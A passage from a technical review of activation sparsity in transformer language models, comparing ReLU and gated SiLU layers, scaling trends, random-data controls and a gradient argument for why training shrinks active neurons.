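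*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reducing computation in the up-projection of one layer of Llama-3-8B: ignoring small entries of the input, and skipping neurons with small gates. Ignoring input entries caused less error at every sparsity level, since a small gate can multiply a large up-projection output.

The shape of the distributions explains much of this. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues found that input entries roughly follow a normal distribution, while intermediate entries follow something closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. In both cases, removing the half of the entries closest to zero changes a long vector little. Those entries account for only 7% of the vector's squared length if the distribution is normal with mean zero, and 3% if it is Laplace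 with mean zero.

A model's tolerance for losing 40% or 50% of a vector's entries is poor evidence that the entries are selective. A vector of random normal numbers has no specialized entries, yet removing the smallest 43% loses about 4.4% of its squared length. The intermediate vector can lose more entries than the input, but multiplication alone could produce much of the difference. The product of two independent normal numbers is large only if neither is small, so products cluster near zero, and about 63% of them can be removed for the same loss of squared length. Gemma 3 12B tolerated losing 43% of the input's entries and 69% of the intermediate vector's.

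This calculation is only a rough baseline, because real gates are not normally distributed, and equal errors in the input and the intermediate vector may not degrade the output equally. But it shows that a gated layer could have a functional sparsity above 60% even if its neurons have not learned to respond selectively. The same reasoning cannot explain a ReLU layer in which 97% of activations are exactly zero, because the baseline there is 50%.

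A more direct test is to rotate the vector before setting its small entries to zero. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ changes its coordinates but not its length, and multiplying the next weight matrix by $Q^\top$ cancels the effect, so the rotation by itself leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If small entries in the original coordinates were especially safe to remove, zeroing small entries after the rotation should change the outputs more than zeroing them without it.

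Liu, Xu and colleagues tried this on the inputs to Llama-3-8B's attention and MLP layers. Removing half the entries raised perplexity from 6.13 to 7.71 without rotation, 7.76 with one rotation shared by all layers, and 7.22 with a separate rotation for each layer. The original coordinates therefore did about as well as the shared rotation and worse than the separate ones. In *RoShift*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) also found less error with rotation. At 50% sparsity in Llama-3.1-8B, the relative squared error in the outputs of the affected weight matrices was 2.1% without rotation and 0.7% with a rotation that took both activations and weights into account.

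These rotations were designed to concentrate a vector's variance in a few coordinates, so they don't show that an arbitrary rotation would do as well. Still, they suggest that input sparsity is a property of the whole vector rather than of its individual entries. Rotating the intermediate vector would be more informative. Liu, Xu and colleagues didn't do this because the entry-by-entry multiplication prevents them from folding the rotation into the weights, but the experiment could still be run with a slower program. If thinning did much more damage after a random rotation, the sparsity would depend on the individual neurons.

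There is some evidence that activations can be compressible, in the sense of occupying few dimensions, without being sparse in the neurons' coordinates. Szatkowski and colleagues measured the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies and doesn't change under rotation. Gate and intermediate vectors had similar effective ranks, but g
ates tolerated much less thinning.

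Another complication is that zero may be the wrong resting value for a SiLU neuron. Song and colleagues found that the outputs of many gates cluster around a value other than zero. If $m_i$ is the median output of gate $i$, the layer can be rewritten exactly as

$$f(x)=\sum_i\big(\sigma(g_i\cdot x)-m_i\big)(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i+Cx,\qquad C=\sum_i m_i\,v_i u_i^\top .$$

The matrix $C$ is the same for every token, so a program can compute it in advance. A neuron whose gate is at its median now contributes nothing to the sum, and more neurons can be removed. At 50% and 60% sparsity, the complete method, which also rotates the inputs, scored 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points higher on average than the earlier method of Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues. The layer still computes the same function, so its functional sparsity depends partly on which gate value counts as "off".

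### Putting ReLU back

Replacing SiLU or GELU with ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into an exact zero, so counting the zeros shows how many pre-activations were already negative. Doing this to a trained model without further training ruins it, as Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues note, partly because ReLU sets even the larger negative outputs to zero.

Mirzadeh and colleagues showed in 2023 that fairly brief further training recovers most of the accuracy lost by switching a model to ReLU. They put ReLU into Falcon 7B and Llama 7B, then trained each on 30 billion tokens, about 3% of the amount in Llama's original training text. In Falcon, the share of zeros rose from 1% to 94%, and average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. In Llama, the share rose from 0% to 62%, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.1%. Both losses exceed the 1% allowed in the definition of critical sparsity,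 though Mirzadeh and colleagues expected more training to reduce them.

The distribution of pre-activations barely changed during this training, so most of Falcon's pre-activations must already have been negative when it used GELU, as in BERT-Large. The shift below zero can therefore happen without ReLU. Llama's gates had shifted only slightly, though, since its 62% is not far above the 50% expected from random weights.

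Mirzadeh and colleagues made Llama sparser by replacing ReLU with $\max(0,z-1)$, which also zeroes pre-activations between 0 and 1. This eliminated about 95% of activations, and after further training, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary ReLU. They also inserted ReLUs after the normalization layers. This zeroed 67% of the entries of Llama's MLP inputs and left average accuracy at 66.4%, so much of the input was dispensable, as with thinning.

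Switching to ReLU late in training does not always work so well. Lomeli and colleagues trained their model with SiLU and changed to ReLU near the end. It reached 79.9% zeros, compared with 94.8% for an otherwise identical model that used ReLU throughout, and its performance was not competitive. This suggests that training with ReLU throughout makes a layer sparser than switching from SiLU late.

Developers moved away from ReLU because smoother functions seemed to train slightly faster and reach better accuracy, but later comparisons found only a small advantage. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens with each of several activation functions of the form $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, where $\beta=1$ gives SiLU, $\beta=1.7$ approximates GELU and a very large $\beta$ approaches ReLU. The models performed similarly, but sparsity rose with $\beta$.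 In the ten models of Luo and colleagues, neither ReLU nor SiLU was consistently better. Cetin and colleagues found that the two functions reached the same final loss at 1.5 billion parameters, though SiLU had slightly higher task accuracy.

Other researchers looked for better replacements than plain ReLU. Zhang, Song and colleagues pretrained models of equal size with four types of MLP and found that squared ReLU gave the best trade-off between sparsity and performance, losing less than 0.1% of its performance at close to 90% sparsity. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes TurboSparse, a method that applies ReLU to both factors of a gated MLP and recovers most of the original performance through continued pretraining. A neuron in this design is active only if both factors are positive. With random weights that happens a quarter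 of the time, so the baseline is already 75% zeros, and 90% sparsity would be less remarkable than in a layer with a single ReLU.

*Bug or Feature²* (2026) gives a reason to switch a model to ReLU late instead of using it from the start: a smooth activation function keeps neurons from dying during training, and brief fine-tuning with ReLU then produces the zero activations.

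## Does sparsity grow with training, data and model size?

ReLU transformers become sparse early in training, then get slightly sparser as they train on more text. SiLU models become less sparse, needing more of their neurons for each token as training continues. Published results on the effect of model size conflict, partly because researchers enlarged different parts of the model and measured different things.

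### The early fall

Li and colleagues recorded the activation ratio of each T5-Base layer throughout training. It fell early from about 50% to a low level, then stayed fairly stable until the run ended at step 100,000, by which time the encoder had processed about 13 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues saw the same early fall in Modded-NanoGPT, which they trained for only 3,300 steps. An average over a whole run therefore includes a dense early phase, and *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports sparsity during training separately from sparsity at the final evaluation. Some vision transformers, however, lose part of their sparsity late in training.

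In BERT, sparsity grows because pre-activations shift below zero. Li and colleagues found that pre-activations behaved similarly with GELU and sigmoid, but not with tanh. The tanh model was also less accurate and was not sparse. A likely reason is that a very negative pre-activation produces an output near zero under ReLU, GELU and sigmoid but near −1 under tanh, so moving below zero does not make a tanh neuron inactive.

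How an MLP layer's sparsity changes during training also depends on the residual connection, which transformers normally use to add the layer's input to its output. When Li and colleagues removed this connection from one encoder layer of T5-Large, that layer's sparsity followed a very different path during training, and the sparsity of the other layers changed a little too.

The number of neurons that matter for a single skill can also shrink during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks MLP neurons by how strongly they support subject-verb agreement (choosing "keys are" over "keys is"), then tests their causal effect. Until about halfway through training, it took fewer and fewer neurons to control agreement to the same degree, while performance stayed constant. This count differs from the activation ratio because a neuron can be active on a token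 without affecting the verb.

### The first and last layers follow different courses

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) followed a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer through a million training steps. They counted the neurons active on a single token, those active at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and those active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

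| Layer | Active per token | Used per sequence | Used per batch | Used in first training batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 87.5% |

The first and last layers have similar activation ratios, but the first layer activates a small set of neurons often, while the last activates nearly all of its neurons but each one rarely. Dividing the per-token share by the per-batch share gives the average activity of the neurons that a batch uses, which is 31% of tokens in the first layer and 3% in the last.

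The per-token ratio dropped first in the last layer, then in each earlier layer in turn. The first layer kept most of its neurons in use for about 8,000 steps and then lost them rapidly, while the remaining ones became active more often. Over the whole run, 84% of the first layer's neurons went out of use and almost none came into use. In the last layer, 12% came into use and 4% went out of use.

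A neuron that is inactive for one batch may still be active for others, so Wild and Anderson tested whether the unused neurons still mattered. At step 50,000, they forced the neurons that were inactive for one batch, about 30% of the total, to zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. Accuracy did not differ measurably from an ordinary run, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. By step 50,000, the model had permanently stopped using the inactive neurons, even if some would still have been active occasionally.

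Wild and Anderson doubt that neurons die by accident, when an unusual batch pushes them below zero. They argue that such accidents should be most common when the learning rate is highest, yet few neurons went out of use in the first 8,000 steps, which include the peak at step 5,000. This evidence is weaker if the cosine decay that followed lasted for the rest of the run. The learning rate would then still have been above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, and most of the losses would have happened at nearly the highest rate. With a peak one third as high, the first layer ended up using 37% of its neurons per batch instead of 13%, although raising the peak above the standard value did not reduce use further.

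### More data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser

The curves that Luo and colleagues fitted to the activation ratios of their ReLU and SiLU models, measured with CETT-PPL-1%, have different forms:

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D)=\exp(-cD^{\alpha}+b)+A_0,\qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D)=-\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}+A_0 .$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens in billions, and $A_0$ is the limit that the activation ratio approaches as $D$ grows. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive and, like $b$, differ from model to model. In the ReLU formula, the exponential term shrinks as $D$ grows, so the ratio falls towards $A_0$. In the SiLU formula, the ratio rises towards $A_0$ as the subtracted term shrinks.

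For the ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the fitted ratio falls from 10.0% after 10 billion tokens to 8.5% after 100 billion, with a limit of 7.2%. For the SiLU model of the same size, it rises from 32.6% to 37.7%, with a limit of 38.3%. More data therefore widens the gap between the ReLU and SiLU models.

The ReLU law describes only the last part of the fall in activation ratio. Luo and colleagues left out measurements from the warm-up period at the start of training, when sparsity fluctuates. Except for the smallest model, the fitted ReLU curves begin at 10% to 11%, so most of the drop from the untrained state has already happened. This also explains how T5's activation ratio could look stable while Luo and colleagues found a continuing decline. At 13 billion tokens, about the length of the T5 run, the fitted ratio of their 0.2-billion-parameter ReLU model is 8.7% and has only two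 percentage points left to fall.

The SiLU result needs more caution. Luo and colleagues chose the permitted output error so that perplexity rose by 1% on average across the last five checkpoints, and applied it to all earlier ones. The rising curve means that later checkpoints need more neurons to stay within that error. It does not show how many neurons an early checkpoint would need to limit its own perplexity increase to 1%, and the trend could be weaker or stronger by that standard.

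Data and training increase together in these experiments, because each curve follows one model as it processes more tokens. Li and colleagues came closer to varying the data itself. They trained image models on ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images and 21 times as many classes, and found that sparsity changed little. The Sparsing Law curves are therefore better read as a slow effect of continued training than of a larger dataset.

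As a test, Luo and colleagues trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, twice the size of their previous largest, on nearly 800 billion tokens. The same type of curve fitted well, with a limit of 6.48% active neurons. By the end of training, the curve was within 0.1 percentage points of that limit.

The table shows the fitted limits. The last two columns, calculated from the fitted curves and the batch sizes, show how long each ReLU model takes to come within one percentage point of its limit.

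| Parameters | ReLU limit | SiLU limit | Tokens needed (ReLU) | Training steps needed (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 6.1% | 40.9% | 36 billion | 110,000 |
| 0.2B | 6.7% | 39.0% | 43 billion | 74,000 |
| 0.4B | 6.9% | 38.5% | 50 billion | 64,000 |
| 0.8B | 7.2% | 38.3% | 133 billion | 113,000 |
| 1.2B | 7.8% | 38.2% | 151 billion | 96,000 |
| 2.4B | 6.5% | – | 336 billion | 160,000 |

Larger models need many more tokens before their sparsity settles. Luo and colleagues suggest that neurons specialize by forming groups with particular functions, and that a stable grouping takes longer to form in a wider layer because far more groupings are possible. But a larger number of possible groupings doesn't mean that training has to search through them. Differences in batch size offer a simpler explanation. The 2.4-billion-parameter model processed more than six times as many tokens per step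 as the smallest one, so it made far fewer weight updates per billion tokens. Across the table, the number of tokens needed varies by a factor of nine, but the number of steps varies by a factor of only 2.5, with no steady trend up to 1.2 billion parameters.

### Three findings about model size

Li and colleagues found that larger T5 models tend to be sparser. They varied the number of layers and the number of neurons per MLP layer separately, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Many middle layers of a 32-layer model had less than 1% of their neurons active, and no layer of the shallower models was that sparse. Widening the MLP layers lowered the percentage of neurons active on each token but raised the number.

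Luo and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on sparsity. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limit rose by 1.7 percentage points in ReLU models and fell by 2.7 points in SiLU models. The limit for the 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model was lower than for four of the five smaller ones, which makes a steady upward trend doubtful. Most of the 71,549 tokens they compared had similar activation ratios in small and large models. The distribution of how often neurons are active was also similar across sizes, except in the first and last layers.

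Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity generally rises with model size. For the intermediate vector, it rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 74% in the largest, and from 44% to 52% across the Llama models. It rose less regularly in Qwen. These models are gated and don't use ReLU, so they are best compared with Luo and colleagues' SiLU models, where sparsity also increased with size, but far less than in Gemma.

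Other measures suggest that larger models are sparser. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that larger transformers activate a lower share of their neurons on each input sequence. Voita and colleagues call the larger OPT models sparser because they have more dead neurons and more neurons that detect particular tokens. Neither is a direct measure of the activation ratio on single tokens.

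### Does the shape of the models explain the disagreement?

Luo and colleagues trained nine ReLU models with about 0.1 billion parameters and different width-depth ratios (the length of the token vector divided by the number of layers). The limit of the activation ratio rose linearly with the width-depth ratio up to about 114, so deeper, narrower models were sparser in this range. Above 114, the limit fluctuated around 8%. Very deep, narrow models had a higher loss, which Luo and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

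Luo and colleagues kept the width-depth ratio between 48 and 56 when they compared model sizes. The ratio varies much more in T5, falling from 43 in T5-Small to 21 in T5-Large when encoder and decoder layers are counted together. Their result suggests that this difference alone would make T5-Large sparser than T5-Small, so part of the apparent effect of size in T5 may be due to shape.

T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B have the same number of layers and the same token vector length, but the number of neurons per MLP layer rises from 4,096 to 16,384 and then to 65,536. This raises the number of neurons per coordinate of the token vector from 4 to 64. Luo and colleagues kept this ratio at 2.5, widening the MLP layers only in step with the token vector. Their finding that model size hardly matters is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that wider MLP layers are sparser.

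Wild and Anderson confirm the effect of MLP width. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 neurons per layer lowered both the share of neurons active per token and the share used per batch. They suggest that a model needs some minimum number of neurons and that additional ones are less useful, but one of their experiments complicates this. They trained a model, counted how many neurons each layer used in a batch, and then trained a new model whose layers had only that many. Each layer of the new model used about the same share of its neurons as before. The first layer, for example, was cut from 32,768 neurons to 7,455 and used 18% of them, compared with 23% before. If the unused neurons in the first model had been surplus, the layers of the new one should have used nearly all of theirs. The new model also performed substantially worse, so the unused neurons did not show that the layers had more capacity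 than they needed.

The number of neurons per coordinate also can't fully explain why wider models are sparser. Li and colleagues widened all the layers of a ResNet-18 together, and the wider versions were still sparser in nearly every layer. But ResNets are convolutional, so this result may not hold for transformers.

Shape explains much less about the gated models. The table shows how the pretrained Gemma and Qwen models differ.

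| Model | Width-depth ratio | Neurons per coordinate | Critical sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75 | 4.0 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37 | 5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 | 5.4 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 128 | 5.3 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 107 | 2.7 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80 | 5.4 | 66% |

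Larger Gemma models are sparser, even though their width-depth ratio is higher, which should make them denser if the ReLU result applied to them. The number of neurons per coordinate doesn't explain the differences in sparsity either, because it is the same in the three largest Gemma models and lowest in the sparsest Qwen model.

Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that uneven scaling of depth and width may explain Qwen's irregular trend. The drop from 3B to 7B fits this explanation, since the 7B model is much wider relative to its depth. But the instruction-tuned versions have the same shapes, and their 3B and 7B models are tied at 60%, so the irregularity must come at least partly from training or measurement noise.

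### Do training length and the choice of measure explain the rest?

Li and colleagues found that larger T5 models were sparser. They trained all sizes for the same number of steps, so the larger models saw less text per parameter, but this can't explain the result because it would make larger models look denser. According to the Sparsing Law, a ReLU model's activation ratio falls towards a limit during training, and larger models need more tokens to approach theirs. At 13 billion tokens, the fitted activation ratio is 7.7% for the model with 0.1 billion parameters and 9.8% for the one with 1.2 billion.

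Training length doesn't explain the differences in sparsity between Gemma models any better. The fitted SiLU curves are almost flat after a few hundred billion tokens, and current models typically train on trillions. If curves from small models still apply, differences in the amount of data should change sparsity by a fraction of a percentage point, but the gap between the smallest and largest Gemma models is 24 points.

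The choice of measure matters more, because critical sparsity depends both on how concentrated the activations are in a few neurons and on how much error the model can tolerate before it gets answers wrong. If two models have identically distributed activations but one scores its correct answers higher by a wider margin, that model can lose more neurons before its accuracy falls by 1%. Its critical sparsity is therefore higher, even though its neurons are no more selective.

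There is evidence that larger models tolerate more error. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied the top-p rule to the MLP layer's input and intermediate vectors together, larger models reached their critical sparsity at a lower $p$, so they could lose more of the total activation. If the activations had only become more concentrated, $p$ would have stayed about the same. They also found that a given $p$ removed a similar share of gate activations in the middle layers of the Gemma and Qwen models they compared. However, the activations' effective rank, as a share of the vector's length, is lower in larger Gemma and Llama models.

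Luo and colleagues set their limit on perplexity instead of accuracy, so a wide margin between answers helps less. This may be why they found a smaller size effect in SiLU models. Their models were also much smaller, with little overlap in size, and the trend could be steeper above a billion parameters. Measuring the Gemma models with CETT-PPL-1% would help distinguish between these explanations.

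The two measures could also show different trends for ReLU models. Li and colleagues counted exact zeros, while CETT-PPL-1% also removes weakly active neurons. If larger models had fewer weakly active neurons, exact zeros could become more common with size while sparsity under CETT-PPL-1% stayed flat. Testing this would require applying both measures to the same series of models.

Studies disagree on how depth affects sparsity. Li and colleagues found that deeper T5 models were sparser, and Luo and colleagues found the same when they made models deeper and narrower. Wild and Anderson compared models with 6, 10 and 14 layers and the same MLP width. They found no clear trend in the share of neurons active per token, though the share used per batch tended to rise with depth. They tested a narrower range of depths than Li and colleagues, whose clearest effect appeared at 32 layers, and they used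 decoder-only models, whereas the T5 results come from an encoder. Either difference could matter, but Luo and colleagues also used decoder-only models, so architecture alone does not fully explain the disagreement.

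## Does the sparsity come from the data or from training itself?

Training makes a ReLU transformer sparse even when its data contain nothing to learn. Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an unlimited supply of both, and most neurons became inactive each time. They suggested that the sparsity comes from how gradient descent changes the weights, and proved that its first step tends to shrink the activations of active neurons. The proof covers only that step and doesn't explain why so many pre-activations end up below zero.

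### Three controls on a vision transformer

Labels could cause sparsity by sorting the data into groups that each need only a few neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels in ImageNet-21k with labels drawn at random from the full set. The share of active neurons fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%, whereas it should have risen if meaningful labels were responsible for sparsity. With entirely random labels, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

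The sparsity could also come from the images. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, since neighbouring pixels usually match and the same edges and textures recur. A model might extract this structure and represent it with few neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced each image with independent random pixels. Again, every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. The first four layers were sparser than with real images, and the last few were denser.

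A large model can memorize random data if it sees the same examples repeatedly, so sparsity might come from having more capacity than the data require. The third experiment ruled this out by generating a new random image and label for every training example. The model trained for the same number of steps as before, but with no repeated examples to memorize, it could do no better than make the same prediction for every image. The first four layers were sparser than in normal training. The next four were considerably denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

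Sparsity therefore doesn't require meaningful labels, natural images or the ability to memorize the training set. Even 20% of neurons active is far below the 50% in an untrained layer. But the data do affect how many neurons are active and in which layers. The controls also can't rule out that structure in the data contributes to sparsity in an ordinary model, because a model trained on photographs could reach a similar percentage for a different reason.

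Switching from one real dataset to another seems to affect sparsity little. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* reports that a ReLU version of ViT-Base had 8.7% of its neurons active after training to classify ImageNet-1K images, and 9.2% after training to match images to captions on a sample of about 43 million pairs.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already connected random labels with inactive neurons in convolutional networks in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). They trained an image network on 20,000 randomly labelled images and then on 25,000 different ones. In some settings, the first stage slowed the second. They attributed this to the later layers specializing in the first set of images, which worsened the problem of inactive ReLUs. In Li and colleagues' transformers, by contrast, entirely random labels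 made the later layers denser.

### What the controls leave open for language models

Li and colleagues ran these three controls on vision transformers, not on T5 or BERT. Random text would differ from random images because text is made of a limited set of tokens, whereas two patches of random pixels are practically never the same. Shuffling a text's words destroys its grammar, but "the" remains common and most words remain rare. A language model trained on shuffled text could therefore become sparse because its neurons become dedicated to particular words, as many early neurons in OPT seem to be.

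Drawing every token at random with equal probability would remove the differences in frequency, but tokens would still repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token would appear about 260,000 times in 13 billion tokens of training text. Even so, this would be the closest equivalent of the endless-data experiment, because the model could not predict any token from the others.

*Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) describes a related test on Gemma 7B, a gated model. The same neurons tend to have relatively large activations throughout a text. This pattern persisted when the input was shuffled words or random tokens, and was perhaps even more consistent than with normal text. Meaningless input is thus enough to produce the pattern in a trained model. But Gemma learned its weights from real text, so the test doesn't show what training on meaningless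 text would do.

The training procedure can greatly change sparsity even when the training text is similar. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* reports that a ReLU T5-Base trained for 100,000 steps on a subset of C4 had 29.9% of its neurons active on test data. Li and colleagues found 2.7% after the same number of steps on C4. The denser model had a test loss of 4.88, a perplexity of about 130, so it may have learned much less. But the two models had the same architecture, so the training settings are the most likely main cause of the gap.

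### Why the first step shrinks active neurons

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Li and colleagues calculated what this does to an active neuron in an untrained network. Suppose the network's output is $V\sigma(p)$, where $p$ contains the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, $\sigma$ is ReLU and column $i$ of $V$ is the output vector $v_i$. For a target $y$, the squared-error loss is

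$$\ell=\tfrac12\lVert V\sigma(p)-y\rVert^2 .$$

If neuron $i$ is active, raising $p_i$ slightly moves the output in the direction $v_i$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=v_i\cdot\big(V\sigma(p)-y\big)=\sigma(p_i)\lVert v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(p_j)\,v_i\cdot v_j-v_i\cdot y .$$

Before training, the entries of $V$ are random with mean zero, and they are independent of the pre-activations and the target. The different columns are also uncorrelated with each other. Averaged over random choices of $V$, the last two terms vanish, which leaves

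$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right]=\sigma(p_i)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2>0 .$$

Descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers $p_i$.

The reason is that an untrained neuron's output vector points in a random direction. An active neuron therefore adds noise to the output, and noise increases the average squared error. Averaging the loss itself over $V$ makes this explicit:

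$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\tfrac12\lVert y\rVert^2+\tfrac12\sum_i\sigma(p_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The second term has the same form as a penalty on squared activations, although the training objective contains no such penalty.

For example, suppose a network has two active neurons, with activations 2 and 1, and a single output number with a target of 1. Each output weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

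| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Output | Output minus target | Gradient, neuron 1 | Gradient, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the third row, the output is too low and neuron 2 raises it, so neuron 2's gradient is negative and gradient descent would make the neuron more active. But each neuron's average gradient over all four rows is positive and equal to its activation. If gradient descent could change the pre-activations directly, a step of size 0.1 would reduce them on average from 2 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.9.

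Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. With this loss, the gradient is $v_i\cdot(q-y)$, where $q$ contains the predicted probabilities. An active neuron raises the scores of the outputs for which $v_i$ has positive entries. Those outputs get more probability, so $v_i\cdot q$ is positive on average. The term $v_i\cdot y$ again averages to zero.

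The theorem applies only to the last hidden layer and the first training step. After that step, $V$ depends on the labels, so the terms that vanished may not vanish in later steps. *Bug or Feature²* extends the result to earlier layers by combining all the layers after a given one into a single matrix. Its columns may be correlated, but their expected dot products are never negative, so the average push is still downwards. The extended proof also holds only at initialization, and it covers stacks of ReLU layers without the attention and normalization of a transformer.

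### Do other activation functions behave as the theorem predicts?

Li and colleagues proved their theorem for ReLU, but in the last hidden layer the squared-error calculation works for any smooth activation function. The average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right]=\sigma(p_i)\,\sigma'(p_i)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 ,$$

so descent moves each pre-activation in whichever direction makes $\sigma(p_i)^2$ smaller. The prediction depends on the shape of $\sigma$:

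- The output of a sigmoid is always positive and shrinks as its input falls, so pre-activations should move down without limit.
- Tanh is zero only at zero, so positive pre-activations should fall and negative ones should rise.
- With GELU, positive pre-activations should fall towards zero, and those below about −0.75 should fall further. Those in between should rise towards zero.

This broadly agrees with the BERT comparison by Li and colleagues, in which GELU and sigmoid behaved like ReLU, but tanh did not. The comparison is only a loose test of the calculation, which describes a single training step, whereas the models trained for 450,000. The calculation also doesn't explain why so many GELU pre-activations pass through the range where they should be rising.

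The similarity between ReLU and GELU also appears in other models. *Bug or Feature²* reports that 89.0% of pre-activations were negative in a 124-million-parameter language model with ReLU, and 89.3% in the same model with GELU. In MaxViT-Tiny, an image model that combines convolutions with attention, the figures were 79.8% with ReLU and 70.5% with GELU.

ReLU is flat exactly where its output is zero, so a ReLU network can't show whether neurons move towards small outputs or towards the flat part of the function. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* separates the two by using activation functions whose flat part has an output of 1.6 or −1.6. In a vision transformer trained with these functions, at least 70% of the neurons in most MLP layers ended up on the flat part, a result that the theorem doesn't predict.

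If pressure towards small activations determined the final state, the neurons should have ended up where the output was zero. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and added trainable offsets to the MLP inputs to strengthen the effect, so it may not represent ordinary training. Still, it suggests the theorem's explanation is incomplete, even for networks where it correctly describes the first step.

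### From shrinking to switching off

In the theorem, the average push on a neuron is proportional to its activation, so the push shrinks as the activation approaches zero. If gradient descent changed each pre-activation separately and in small steps, active neurons would keep getting weaker but never switch off.

Descent actually changes a neuron's input weights, which all tokens share. If the gradient on $p_i$ is $g$ for a token with vector $x$, a step of size $\eta$ changes $k_i$ by $-\eta g x$. The same neuron's pre-activation for another token $x'$ then changes by

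$$-\eta\,g\,(x\cdot x') .$$

When two tokens' input vectors point in similar directions, lowering a neuron's pre-activation on one token also lowers it on the other. Suppose a neuron has pre-activations of 2 on one token and 0.1 on another, both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. If the gradients equal the activations and the step size is 0.1, the first pre-activation falls to about 1.79 and the second falls below zero, to −0.07, mostly because of the first token's gradient.

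A bias term would have the same effect on every token. Without biases, as in T5, a general shift below zero would require the token vectors to have much in common, because changes from unrelated vectors would tend to cancel out. The calculation shows that activations can shrink until they switch off, but not how often this happens in a real transformer.

*Bug or Feature²* proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the average weight becomes negative. If a layer's inputs have passed through ReLU, none of them is negative. A positive gradient on a pre-activation then lowers every weight attached to a nonzero input, and a layer with mostly negative weights and no negative inputs produces negative pre-activations. In a five-layer ReLU network trained on random inputs and targets, the average weight fell below zero in every layer except the first, whose inputs had both signs.

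This mechanism doesn't transfer easily to a transformer's MLP layer. The layer's inputs don't come directly from a ReLU, so they can be negative. In the small language model, their entries ranged on average from about −6.7 to 7.5. The argument therefore applies to the output weights $v_i$, whose inputs are activations, but not to the input weights $k_i$, which determine whether the neuron is active.

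The paper attributes activation sparsity to weights drifting negative, but its own experiments also suggest that this drift is neither sufficient nor necessary. Adding a residual connection to a simple ReLU network left the drift much the same, but the share of zeros fell from about 60% to about 40%, lower than in an untrained network. In MaxViT-Tiny with GELU or SiLU, the average weight rose slightly, yet about 70% of pre-activations were negative.

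ReLU's zero gradient for negative inputs may keep some neurons inactive, but it does not explain the overall level of sparsity in the small language model. If a neuron is inactive on every token in a batch, its input weights receive no gradient from the loss, so it can become active again only if the vectors entering the layer change. The model was also trained with a modified ReLU that has the same outputs but passes a nonzero gradient back through inactive neurons. With this change, 89.1% of pre-activations were negative, almost exactly the same as with ordinary ReLU.

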